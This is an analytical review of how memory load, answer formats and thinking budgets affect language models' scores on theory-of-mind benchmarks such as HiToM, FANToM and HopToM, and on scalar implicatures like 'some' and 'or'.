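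Accuracy per step may also fall simply because a task is longer. In the rotation task that He and colleagues gave to Qwen3, the 32-billion-parameter model with full thinking got 62% right for 4 rotations. If accuracy per rotation stayed the same, that result predicts 0.62² = 38% for 8 rotations, but the model got 29%. Its implied accuracy per rotation fell from about 89% to 86%. Two lengths are too few to show how the decline would continue.

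More capable models make far fewer errors per step. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18 of 40 questions (45%) about Guo and colleagues' logs of 2,048 parcel movements. If every movement mattered to the answer and accuracy was constant, that score would require 99.96% accuracy per movement. If only one movement in eight mattered, it would still require 99.7%.

Even at the lower rate, the model would correctly follow a story of six such events 98% of the time. The figure for social events is probably lower, because the reader often has to infer who noticed what, which makes them harder to record than parcel movements. Still, for a model like this, memory load is much less likely to distort results on a short story than in a long negotiation.

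### Do demanding tests penalize smaller models more?

Hu and Frank predicted that auxiliary demands hurt less capable models more, and the way errors multiply is one reason to expect this. In 2024, they tested the prediction by giving 13 openly available models with 1 to 70 billion parameters the same problems in a more demanding and a less demanding form.

In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the question is how much the coat costs. In the demanding form, the model had to write the answer, $1.50. In the less demanding form, the researchers only checked whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than a tempting wrong one. In the demanding form of a grammar test, the model had to say which of two sentences was more grammatical. In the less demanding form, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the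 sentences themselves.

Models generally scored higher on the less demanding form, and the difference tended to be smaller for larger models. This pattern was statistically significant for number patterns, grammar and word prediction, but not for problems like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points in its training. The model's ability to complete number patterns appeared earlier on the less demanding form, and the difference shrank as training went on.

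On tasks scored right or wrong, the researchers measured the difference in log odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). This reduces distortion when scores are near the floor or ceiling. In the table above, going from 2 steps to 17 makes the gap in percentage points more than five times as large, but the gap in log odds grows only from 1.7 to 2.0.

These results bear only indirectly on social reasoning. None of the four tasks involved reasoning about other minds, and the added demands came from the format of the question or answer, not from memory load. The models had no training in following instructions and weren't reasoning models. They are also several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence for the general idea than for any estimate of how much load hurts small models today.

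Researchers have since applied the idea to theory of mind. Hu and colleagues discuss a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Several older models correctly answered that Sam, who can't see inside, believes the bag contains chocolate. When experimenters made the bag transparent, the models gave the same answer. This seemed to show that the models had only learned the pattern of the original test.

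But people also do worse on such altered stories, although not as badly as those models did. A model might also fail because it doesn't connect "transparent" with what Sam can see. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that spelling out such physical implications removes many of the errors on the altered tasks. In those cases, the models could draw the social inference once they had the physical fact, so they had lacked physical knowledge rather than memory. A list of who saw what would help locate memory failures in the same way.

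Hu and colleagues expect this problem to grow. As models improve, test writers need harder tests to find any failures, and they may add difficulty by using longer texts, more characters or unfamiliar vocabulary. The tests then increasingly measure how well a model copes with those additions.

### Does memory explain a model's lead over people?

Memory load can also put people at a disadvantage. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with adults in the United Kingdom. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with twenty true-or-false statements, ten about plain facts and ten about what the characters think and feel.

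The test is modeled on the Imposing Memory Task, which psychologists have used with adults since the late 1990s. The factual statements serve as a memory control because they are about as long and complex as the statements about mental states but require only recall. Someone who gets the facts right and the mental states wrong probably hasn't just forgotten the story.

The hardest statements were sixth-order. An illustrative example would be "Ann hopes that Ben thinks that Carla knows that Dan believes that Eve wants to leave." Street and colleagues count the reader's mind as the first order, so the same sentence is fifth-order by the convention used for the marble story.

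On these statements, GPT-4 got 93% right and people got 82%. GPT-4 had to answer with a single token, so thinking time played no part in its score. But it always had the story in its input, while half of the people answered after the story had disappeared from the screen. Street and colleagues suggest that keeping track of such deeply nested sentences may also strain people's memory.

GPT-4 may not really have been better than people. The researchers presented each order's 14 statements under four conditions, which gave 56 answers per order. GPT-4 got 4 wrong and people got 10 wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, although the paper describes GPT-4 as exceeding human performance. Getting one statement wrong under all four conditions lowers a score by 7 percentage points, so the whole gap amounts to one and a half statements.

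People's scores also don't fall steadily as the nesting gets deeper. They got 82% right at the fourth order, 98% at the fifth and 82% at the sixth. At the fifth order, they did significantly better than GPT-4, which got 82%. If only the load from nesting mattered, people should have done worse at the fifth order than at the fourth.

In a 2024 preprint of the same study, Street and colleagues compared people who could see the story with people who couldn't. Hiding it lowered the score on mental states from 92.1% to 88.6%, and on facts from 99.3% to 95.7%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but they were almost the same size, which suggests that having to remember the story hurt recall and social inference about equally.

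The drop on mental states is 5 of 140 answers, but Street and colleagues don't break this comparison down by order. If those 5 were spread evenly over the five orders, letting everyone see the story would raise the human score at the sixth order only from 82% to 84%. If all 5 were at the sixth order, the score would rise to 91%, close to GPT-4's 93%.

Their scoring method also hides forgetting. About 50 people judged each statement in each condition, and the researchers kept only the majority's answer. If forgetting lowered the share of people who got a statement right from 90% to 60%, the majority would still be right and the human score would stay the same. The small effect of hiding the story is therefore weak evidence that memory didn't matter. Because the 82% score is based on majority answers, an average individual would probably score lower.

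The factual statements help explain the weaker models' low scores on mental states. GPT-3.5 got only 53% of the mental-state statements right, which is no better than chance, but it also got only 63% of the factual ones right. It may have failed on mental states for the same reasons it failed on plain facts. LaMDA, a Google model with 35 billion parameters, answered "true" to everything and so scored 50% on both.

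Results from two of Google's other models suggest that a test's format can create an apparent effect of size. PaLM and Flan-PaLM both have 540 billion parameters, but Flan-PaLM had extra training in following instructions. It got 84% of the mental-state statements right, compared with 59% for PaLM. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the question ended in "true or false", but only 47% of the time when it ended in "false or true". PaLM apparently had trouble with the question itself, so its score is weak evidence of how well it understood the characters.

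### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability a subject has, from performance, what the subject does under particular conditions. The dinner guest who forgot that Paul was in the kitchen was competent at reasoning about what Paul knew but performed badly that evening. Hu and colleagues argue that a scientific test should isolate competence. They recommend that researchers list each test's auxiliary demands and add control conditions that show whether the subject can cope with those demands.

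One could object that coping with load is part of social skill. People rarely get a list of who knows what during a conversation. Mills and colleagues chose their task because people often have to keep other things in mind while dealing with someone. The adults in the director task surely understood that a person can't see through the back of a shelf, but they differed in how reliably they used that understanding. Someone who rarely uses it will often misread others.

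Street and colleagues give another example: people with autism often pass structured theory-of-mind tests when prompted directly, but struggle to apply the same reasoning spontaneously. A test that removes every other demand may overstate how well they manage in daily life. Apperly and colleagues' finding supports a stronger version of the objection. If the hard part of reasoning about a false belief is holding it in mind and using it, a test that removes this burden also removes part of the ability.

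The objection is convincing when the goal is to predict how a system will behave. An assistant that helps a family plan a surprise party over several weeks can ruin the surprise by forgetting who knows about the party as easily as by misjudging what someone would guess. A test without memory load would miss the forgetting.

The objection is weaker when researchers want to know why a longer thinking budget raises a score. Testing each budget with and without giving the model an accurate record of events would show how it performs under load and how much of the benefit comes from tracking those events. If longer thinking helps with tracking, scores should also rise on long non-social tasks. Better social inference should also raise scores on short stories, provided they are hard enough that the model doesn't already score near the maximum.

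The experimenter still has to decide what to put in the record. For the marble story, a list of who saw each event leaves the model to infer beliefs, while a list of who believes what gives away the answer. Sally's look through the window is harder to classify. If the record states that Anne didn't notice Sally, the model has less to infer about Anne's mind, but if the record omits this, the model has to remember it from the story. How much the task tests memory rather than social reasoning therefore depends partly on how the experimenter writes the record.

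## Does longer thinking raise scores on questions about other minds?

Researchers who study thinking time usually run a spectator test with the whole story in the model's input, and compare scores with more and less thinking. They rarely give the model a record of who saw what. A broad comparison from early 2026 found that longer thinking often lowers scores, while a test of newer models later that year found large gains on the hardest questions. The earlier comparison's method may explain much of this conflict.

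### Nine models on three tests

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Two Qwen3 networks appear twice, once with thinking on and once with it off.

The stories in HiToM extend the Sally-Anne test. Several characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave one at a time, and some later tell others, truthfully or not, where it is. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), each story comes with five questions, from order zero (where the object really is) to order four. Each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing gets about 6.7% right.

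ToMATO uses conversations between two language models that play characters with unequal information. Its questions go up to second order and ask what a character believes, wants, feels, intends or knows. The correct answers come from the thoughts each model wrote for its character. ToMBench's 2,860 questions cover a similar range of mental states and also stop at second order.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with thinking.

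| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning version did better in every pair on ToMBench and worse in every pair on ToMATO. On HiToM it did better in two pairs and worse in three. Gong and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no definite advantage in theory of mind. However, only the two Qwen pairs use the same network for both versions, and on HiToM the reasoning version did better in one of them and worse in the other.

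Thinking seems to have helped mainly with questions about beliefs. On ToMBench, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these from 65.6% to 83.3%. Scores for desires, emotions and intentions rose by less than 3 points, and the score for knowledge fell from 55.5% to 47.9%. A character's belief usually follows from what the character has seen, so a model can work it out step by step. A reader often has to guess what someone wants or feels from a few hints, and longer thinking doesn't add any.

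On ToMATO, thinking barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on first-order beliefs (71.7% without, 71.9% with) but lowered its accuracy on second-order beliefs from 59.5% to 49.3%. The gap was larger on HiToM, where DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 98.8% at order zero to 19.6% at order four, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 97.9% to 60.8%. R1 almost always located the object correctly, so losing track of the object doesn't explain the drop. It may have lost track of who saw each move, drawn the wrong inference or failed to give an answer.

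Gong and colleagues also sorted wrong answers by type of mistake, though they don't report how often each type occurred. In one type, the model updates a character's belief based on an event that happened after the character left the room. In another, it answers from its own point of view, or gives Ben's belief when asked what Anne thinks Ben believes. The first looks more like a failure to keep track of who was present, and the second more like a failure to take a character's perspective.

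### What a HiToM score measures

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited HiToM and found features that make these scores harder to interpret. The published test contains every question twice, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step.

Gong and colleagues appear to have used both copies. In a separate experiment, they report that a step-by-step instruction raised Qwen3-32B's score from 52.5% to 64.7% and DeepSeek-V3's from 66.5% to 72.3%. The averages of those pairs, 58.6% and 69.4%, exactly match the table's scores for the two models without thinking. The "non-thinking" models therefore probably wrote out their reasoning on half the questions.

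The table may understate how much written reasoning helped Qwen3-32B. The model got 52.5% right with a plain prompt, 64.7% when told to reason step by step, and 68.0% in thinking mode. DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher when told to reason step by step, but DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than V3 did with either prompt.

The audit also found that the two copies have different answer keys for 138 of the 600 questions, all at second order or above. If Gong and colleagues scored by those keys, a model that always gave the same answer to both copies could get at most 88.5% overall and 77% at fourth order.

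Many HiToM questions also require less reasoning than their wording suggests. Suppose Anne, Ben, Carla and Dan watch someone move the marble for the last time, and all see one another watching. The question "Where does Anne think Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks the marble is?" has the same answer as "Where is the marble?" You et al. identify the event that determines the answer at each layer of such a question (what Anne thinks, what Anne thinks Ben thinks, and so on). The number of different events is the question's effective order, which is one in this example.

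Only 3 of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and 89 have an effective order of one or two. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer matches the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. A model can therefore get many of them right by ignoring some of the names. DeepSeek-V3 scored between 60% and 65% at every order from first to fourth. Its accuracy should have fallen at higher orders if it had worked through every layer, so it may have relied on such shortcuts.

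### Does long deliberation itself do harm?

Gong and colleagues argue that reasoning models fail on hard social questions because they think for too long. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct answers tend to be much shorter.

This pattern alone is weak evidence, because a hard question can make a model both think longer and fail more often. For example, a model might write 300 words on easy questions and get 95% of them right. On hard questions it might write 1,500 words and get 40% right, compared with 20% without thinking. Its long answers would be wrong far more often than its short ones, even though thinking doubled its score on the hard questions. *Think or Not?* found that longer chains of reasoning drift further from an ideal line of reasoning and add less information per step, especially when the answer is wrong, but question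 difficulty could explain that finding too.

Changing the thinking budget on the same questions avoids this problem. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's effort level, its HiToM score fell from 83.8% at the lowest level to 69.3% at the highest, while its ToMATO and ToMBench scores barely changed. When they made Qwen3-8B answer after at most 1,500 tokens of thinking, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, compared with 55.8% with thinking off.

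The output budget clearly affected the score in these experiments, perhaps because it cut answers short rather than because long deliberation caused mistakes. Gong and colleagues limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust it. At 4 to 4.5 characters per token, that is about 8,200 to 9,200 characters, and R1's wrong answers cluster around that length. Many of them may have ended before R1 reached a conclusion, and an unfinished answer would count as wrong.

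An output limit could also explain the result for o3. Its hidden thinking counts toward the limit, so more of its answers would be cut off at high effort. *O4-mini returns empty response because reasoning token used all the completion token*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes this failure in another of the tested models. If o3 finished every answer at the lowest effort, and its unfinished answers at the highest effort would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, then about 17% of the high-effort answers being unfinished would be enough to explain the whole drop. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives about a third.

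Capping the thinking would fix this problem by forcing the model to answer before it reaches the output limit. For Qwen3-32B, the best cap on HiToM was 2,000 tokens, only 48 below that limit. This cap hardly shortens the thinking, so any gain more likely comes from getting an answer at all than from shorter thinking.

Gong and colleagues also went against the developer's advice by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable next token. Qwen warns against this in Qwen3-8B's thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions", and a model stuck in a loop always hits the token limit. Qwen also recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most questions, 16 times as many as the researchers allowed.

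The output limit is still only an inferred cause. Gong and colleagues don't report how many answers reached it, and one figure caption says the runs without a cap on thinking had no token limit. But the scores they report for those runs are identical to those in the main comparison, so they are probably the same runs. Repeating the experiment with room for 32,768 tokens and counting the unfinished answers would show whether the limit was the cause.

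### Answer options and two interventions

Gong and colleagues' other explanation is that reasoning models look for reasons to pick one of HiToM's 15 answer options instead of working out the answer from the story. When they removed the options and had the models name the place themselves, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with thinking on rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's score fell from about 56% to 51%.

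The output limit could also contribute to this result. A model that considers 15 options one after another uses up tokens, so removing the options may help it finish within the limit.

Answer options don't have a consistent effect on newer models either. You et al. wrote a test and gave it to four models in two formats, open-ended and with seven answer options, without requesting extended thinking. Adding the options raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0% to 92.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34.2% to 44.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 36.2% to 30.0%, and GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. You et al. suggest that options can give models cues and let them eliminate answers, but can also introduce biases. The large change for Opus 5.5 suggests that scores from tests with different answer formats can't be safely compared.

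Gong and colleagues designed two interventions based on their explanations. One, Slow-to-Fast, counts how often the model writes "wait", a word that often precedes a second look at its reasoning. When the model is about to write it a third time, the program inserts a sentence telling the model to answer. On HiToM, this raised the score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 55.7%, while Qwen3-32B stayed at 68%. On ToMATO, Qwen3-8B gained 5 points and the other four models changed by 1.5 points or less. On ToMBench, no model gained noticeably and one lost 3 points.

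On HiToM, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% with its thinking capped at 1,500 tokens and 55.7% with a rule that counted how often it wrote "wait". This gap is more consistent with the model running out of output space than with harmful deliberation. The cap always leaves room for an answer, whereas a model can reach the output limit without writing "wait" three times. If second-guessing were the main problem, the rule aimed at it should do about as well as a cap that ignores what the model writes.

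The second intervention, Think-to-Match, hides the answer options until the model has finished thinking. It improved scores on HiToM but not on the other two tests. HiToM questions have one definite answer, which the model can find without seeing the options. In one ToMBench question, one girl smiles at another while they watch children play, and the model has to explain why. Without the options, the model decided the smile might signal an agreement to go to the park. The closest option was that she wanted to suggest making new friends together. Many explanations fit such a scene, so the options show the model what kind of answer the test writer had in mind.

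### Steadier use of an existing ability?

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about reasoning models from a smaller set of tests. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 at high effort, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with thinking on and off. They gave full credit only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and half credit if the answer came close or the model changed its mind.

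The standard tests were too easy to show much about whether longer thinking helps. Every model got full marks on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories except Grok-3-mini, which made a mistake on the second-order ones. Claude did equally well overall with and without thinking on the Strange Stories test, in which models must explain why a character says something untrue, such as a white lie, a sarcastic remark or a double bluff.

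On an Imposing Memory test, the kind that Street and colleagues adapted, Claude answered all the questions correctly with thinking and 92% without it. Thinking improved its answers about both mental states and plain facts, so some of the gain may have come from reading the story more carefully.

The clearest difference appeared on altered versions of simple false-belief stories. De Haan and colleagues wrote new ones so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Across the 14 items, Claude averaged 71% with thinking and 50% without, while the other reasoning models averaged between 64% and 68%.

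In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, writes a label that says "nike shoes" and then reads it. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it said that Jake had packed the toys himself and corrected its answer. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model already had the ability and that thinking helps it find the right line of reasoning more reliably. They cite earlier work on other tasks, which found that training by reward mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach.

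De Haan and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Claude's whole advantage from thinking is half credit on six items. The scoring also favors thinking models, because a model that revises its answer while thinking can still get full credit, while one that revises it when asked "why?" gets half. The follow-up question also gives the non-thinking model more room to reason, so its correction may reflect extra computation as much as an existing ability. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that Claude with thinking off is not the same as the model before reasoning training, and that they can't quantify the effect of reasoning.

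Thinking didn't help with two kinds of alteration. In one, the container is transparent. In the other, the object lies on top of something instead of inside it, so a returning character can see it. GPT-5 got half credit on the transparent containers, and every other score on these items was zero. In its thinking summary for one of these stories, Claude called the problem "a classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer. It used the extra steps to apply a familiar pattern and missed that the character could see the object.

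De Haan and colleagues also reproduce scores from Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper on thought-tracing, a method for guiding a model's reasoning about other minds. These scores are more useful than the comparisons between models because they cover several effort levels. On the strictest measure in FANToM, a test about group conversations, o1's score rose from 28.3% at low effort to 30.2% at medium and 37.9% at high. GPT-4o scored 11.1%.

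On a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, o3-mini's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 62.5% at low effort to 99.5% at high effort. But on true-belief questions, where the character knows where the object is, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so the average stayed at 64%. With more thinking, o3-mini increasingly answered as if characters were mistaken, whether they were or not. A test with only false-belief questions would have shown a misleading gain of 37 points. The pattern did not hold for o1, whose accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.0% on true-belief questions and stayed near 97% on false-belief questions.

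### Who knows what in a group conversation

FANToM, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses small talk among several people, some of whom leave or arrive partway through. Each set of questions concerns a piece of information that some participants missed. The model has to say what a given person believes about it, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. A set counts toward the strict score only if every answer is right. In 2023, graduate students scored 87.5% on this measure and the best model, GPT-4, scored 12.3%.

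A 2026 rerun used 174 of the test's 870 sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. A language model graded the rerun's answers, while the original study used simple text matching, so the comparison with the 2023 scores is approximate. Even so, these models had closed most of the gap between GPT-4 and people.

The models were better at choosing between two descriptions of a belief than at listing everyone who knew something. Opus 4.8 assumed that a man knew about another guest's volunteer trip to Ecuador, although he had joined the conversation after the guest had talked about it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left someone off a list because that person had never explicitly confirmed hearing the information.

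Some answer keys are debatable. In one conversation, Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know what he told the group earlier. A model answered that he thinks she knows, which makes sense if he has mistaken her for Elena.

Strict scoring also magnifies small differences, just as long tests do. If errors are independent, a model that answers 94% of questions correctly would get all six right in 69% of sets of six. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, scored 324 of FANToM's belief questions one at a time. GPT-5.4 got 88.0% of them right when told to reason step by step, and Gemini 3 Flash got 83.0%.

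A list question also requires more record-keeping, because the model has to work out whether each person in the conversation was present at the right moment. The human participants scored about the same on every type of question, which suggests they drew on one stable picture of the conversation. The rerun didn't vary thinking time, so it doesn't show whether more thinking time would close the remaining gap.

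### Newer models and harder questions

Lei and colleagues also tested newer models on 400 HiToM questions. When told to reason step by step, GPT-5.4 got 77.8% right, Gemini 3 Flash 92.3% and Qwen3.5-27B 90.5%. The researchers then had the models follow a fixed procedure. To work out what Anne thinks Ben thinks, for example, the model first reconstructs the story as Anne knows it, then works out Ben's view from that version. With this procedure, GPT-5.4 got every question right.

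With GPT-5.4, the procedure scored higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning and used about 6,600 tokens per question, compared with 600. Raising the effort level within the procedure from low to high did not reduce accuracy either. GPT-5.4 stayed at 100%, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 97.3% to 98.5%. Scores this close to the maximum had little room to improve, but a fall like o3's would still have been visible. The procedure may have prevented one by keeping the models' reasoning on track.

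The strongest evidence that thinking helps comes from HopToM, the test that You and colleagues wrote after their audit. They decided who would see what before writing each story, so that every layer of a main question depends on a different event and a fourth-order question requires four events. Most questions in the main experiments are open-ended, which avoids the problem of answer options.

The table gives the average scores of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tested in September 2026, on the hardest questions. The first row covers both stories and dialogues, while the second covers only stories, so small differences between them mean little.

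| Setting | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|
| No extended thinking requested | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Told to reason step by step | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Extended thinking | 60.5% | 57.9% |

Extended thinking tripled the score at fourth order, where R1 had done badly on HiToM. Gong and colleagues used different models and a different test, so the contrast doesn't prove that the output limit caused the earlier result. But it shows that longer thinking doesn't generally harm a model's reasoning about deeply nested beliefs.

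You et al. also tried to separate record-keeping from answering. They had each model turn a story into a list of who learned of each change and who knew that others had learned of it. A program then searched this list for the answer. With thinking on, this method raised the average score on fourth-order questions from 60.5% to 83.2%.

In a further check on 90 questions without extended thinking, the program got 73.1% right with the models' own records and 100% with correct ones. Its mistakes on those questions therefore came from the records, not from the final search. Faulty records can reflect poor social reasoning as well as poor memory, because recording who knew that someone else was watching requires a social inference. A model that omits that fact may have overlooked a sentence or misjudged what a character would notice.

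When the models had to search their own records, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 did about as well as the program, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 29.2%. Those two models also had trouble applying the rules that connect the facts to a nested belief, so keeping the facts in a list wasn't enough.

Twenty people took a small part of the same test, with 27 questions about three stories. They got 6.7% of the main fourth-order questions and 11.7% of the fifth-order questions right, far below the models with extended thinking. But unlike the models, they couldn't reread a story while answering. They got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, although most adults find an ordinary false-belief question easy, so they had probably lost track of the stories before the nested beliefs became a problem.

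## Does longer thinking bring a model closer to what a speaker meant?

Working out what someone meant by a remark is also an inference about another mind, but the remark may be only one sentence long, which leaves a reader almost nothing to keep track of. If longer thinking changes how a model understands such a sentence, the change probably doesn't come from keeping track of information better or worse.

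When a teacher says "some students passed", listeners usually conclude that not all of them did. The sentence is still literally true if everyone passed, but listeners expect a teacher who knew that to say "all". A meaning that a speaker conveys in this way without stating it is an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "Some students passed. In fact, all of them did." Similarly, a host who offers "soup or salad" usually means that guests can't have both. The literal readings of "some" and "or" allow for "all" and "both", while the enriched readings, which include the implicature, rule them out.

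### Does enrichment take effort?

According to relevance theory, listeners can stop at the literal reading, and they enrich it, for example from "some" to "some but not all", only when that is worth the effort. The linguist Stephen Levinson argues that listeners enrich "some" automatically, and that cancelling the enrichment when it doesn't fit the context takes effort. If thinking supplies the effort, a model that thinks for longer should give more enriched readings under relevance theory and more literal ones under Levinson's account.

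Psychologists have tested the two accounts by limiting people's time or burdening their memory. In *Some utterances are underinformative* (2004), Bott and Noveck asked adults to judge sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true on the literal reading and false on the enriched one. People took longer to reach the enriched reading, and a time limit made them answer literally more often.

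In *When People Are More Logical Under Cognitive Load*, De Neys and Schaeken (2007) had 56 students memorize a dot pattern before each sentence. The students chose the enriched reading for an average of 7.89 sentences out of 10 with an easy pattern and 7.32 with a hard one. The load didn't affect their answers to plainly true or false sentences. De Neys and Schaeken concede that the effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction from the one Levinson's account predicts.

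Marty and Chemla (2013), in *Scalar implicatures*, found a larger effect in 16 French speakers, whose enriched readings fell from 54% to 34% under a heavier load. As a matched control, they also tested sentences such as "Only some snakes are reptiles", which state the "not all" part outright. Participants correctly rejected 72% to 79% of these under either load. Since the load barely interfered with understanding "not all", Marty and Chemla conclude that it affected the decision whether to enrich the sentence.

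Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that inferring what a speaker implies always takes effort. In *Scalar inferences and cognitive load* (2019), Van Tiel, Marty and colleagues tested seven words and found that people under load drew fewer inferences from "some", "or" and three others, but not from "low" and "scarce". For example, "the battery is low" implies that it isn't empty, and people drew that inference just as often under load. The researchers suggest that the effort comes from adding negative information such as "not all". The effect of load was hard to detect, and the pattern across the seven words became consistent only when they combined two experiments. In *'But' Implicatures* (2016), Janssens and Schaeken also found no effect of load on implicatures from "but".

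Giving people extra time is the closest human counterpart to a longer thinking budget, and its effect is uncertain. In an experiment by Chevallier and colleagues, making people wait three seconds before answering raised enriched readings of "or" from 25% to 48%. Van Tiel and colleagues repeated the procedure with more people and found no reliable effect for any of the seven words they tested.

### The same model with more and less thinking

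In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two predictions on 40 open and seven closed reasoning models. In a typical question, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say, yes or no, whether the speaker thinks that some boys don't play. "Yes" is the enriched answer and "no" is the literal one.

The researchers kept each model's weights fixed and varied only its thinking. They switched thinking off where they could, and gave models without a switch an empty thinking block. For most closed models and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, they compared the lowest and highest thinking settings.

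With longer thinking, 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both more literally. Four models moved the other way, five showed no clear change, and one became more literal only in the yes-or-no format. The researchers didn't correct this count for the number of tests, but chance alone would produce only about two such models.

The table shows how thinking changed the share of enriched readings, in percentage points. In the three-option format, the model assumes the first sentence is true and chooses whether the second must be true, may be true or must be false.

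| Model | "Some", yes or no | "Or", yes or no | "Some", three options | "Or", three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | −34.0 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | −38.0 | −19.7 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | −6.2 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | −5.1 | −15.6 |

The yes-or-no figures for the Qwen models come from only about 30 sentences per word. On a larger set of 300 sentences with "some", Qwen3-8B's enriched readings fell from 38.8% to 1.1%.

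An output limit may explain why o3's scores on belief questions fell at high effort, but it is a less likely cause here. Kou and colleagues allowed the open models 8,192 tokens of thinking. When an answer had no clear choice, they excluded it from the calculation instead of counting it as literal.

But the wording of the question matters a lot. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more enriched answers in the yes-or-no format and fewer in the three-option format. Much of its rise came from a growing tendency to say "yes". It also said "yes" more often when the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, and it gave fewer enriched answers when they reworded the question to make "no" the enriched answer. Claude Opus 4.8 gave somewhat more enriched answers whether the enriched answer was "yes" or "no", so its smaller rise seems genuine. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4 only in the yes-or-no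 format, so its rise could be genuine or could come from a tendency to say "yes".

The same check weakens the result for Qwen3-8B. On the reworded question, thinking raised its enriched answers by 22.7 points from almost zero, so part of its apparent literalness may be a tendency to say "no". GPT-5 provides better evidence. When the speaker's sentence was removed, high effort made GPT-5 say "yes" more often. That tendency alone should have increased its enriched answers when the sentence was included, but they fell.

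The three-option format removes the problem of "yes" and "no", and 21 of the 24 models tested on it became more literal with longer thinking on at least one of the two words. But models tested this way have to say what follows from a sentence, which encourages a logical answer. The direction of the change is therefore well supported for most models, though its size depends on how the experimenter asks the question.

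### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out when the reading changes, Kou and colleagues let a model think until it stopped on its own, then had it answer from only the first 32 tokens of its thinking, the first 64, and so on up to 2,048. *S1Arena-MM* used much the same method.

With no thinking text, Qwen3-8B chose the enriched reading of "some" 35.8% of the time, close to its result with thinking switched off. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of thinking, then fell to 1.1% by the end of the thinking. Results for "or" followed the same pattern. In 67.4% of individual runs on "some", the model gave the enriched answer at least once when its thinking was cut short early, but its final answer was literal.

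In a separate test, the researchers set a thinking budget and had the model think afresh each time. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B's enriched readings rose by 37.2 points with a budget of 128 tokens and by 5.1 points with 512, but fell by 21.8 points with 1,024. The early rise is larger than with the cut text, but this test used fewer sentences and ended the thinking with a phrase about limited time. With either method, researchers who tested only one short budget could have reached the opposite conclusion about thinking.

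Kou and colleagues describe the pattern as entertaining the enriched reading and then cancelling it, which fits Levinson's account better than relevance theory. However, Qwen3-8B chose the enriched reading, the supposed default, in well under half of cases before it began to think. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate of enriched readings fell without first rising. A forced answer may not reflect a conclusion the model had already reached. Cutting Qwen3.5-9B's thinking short produced so many invalid answers that the researchers had to discard nearly two thirds of the runs on "some".

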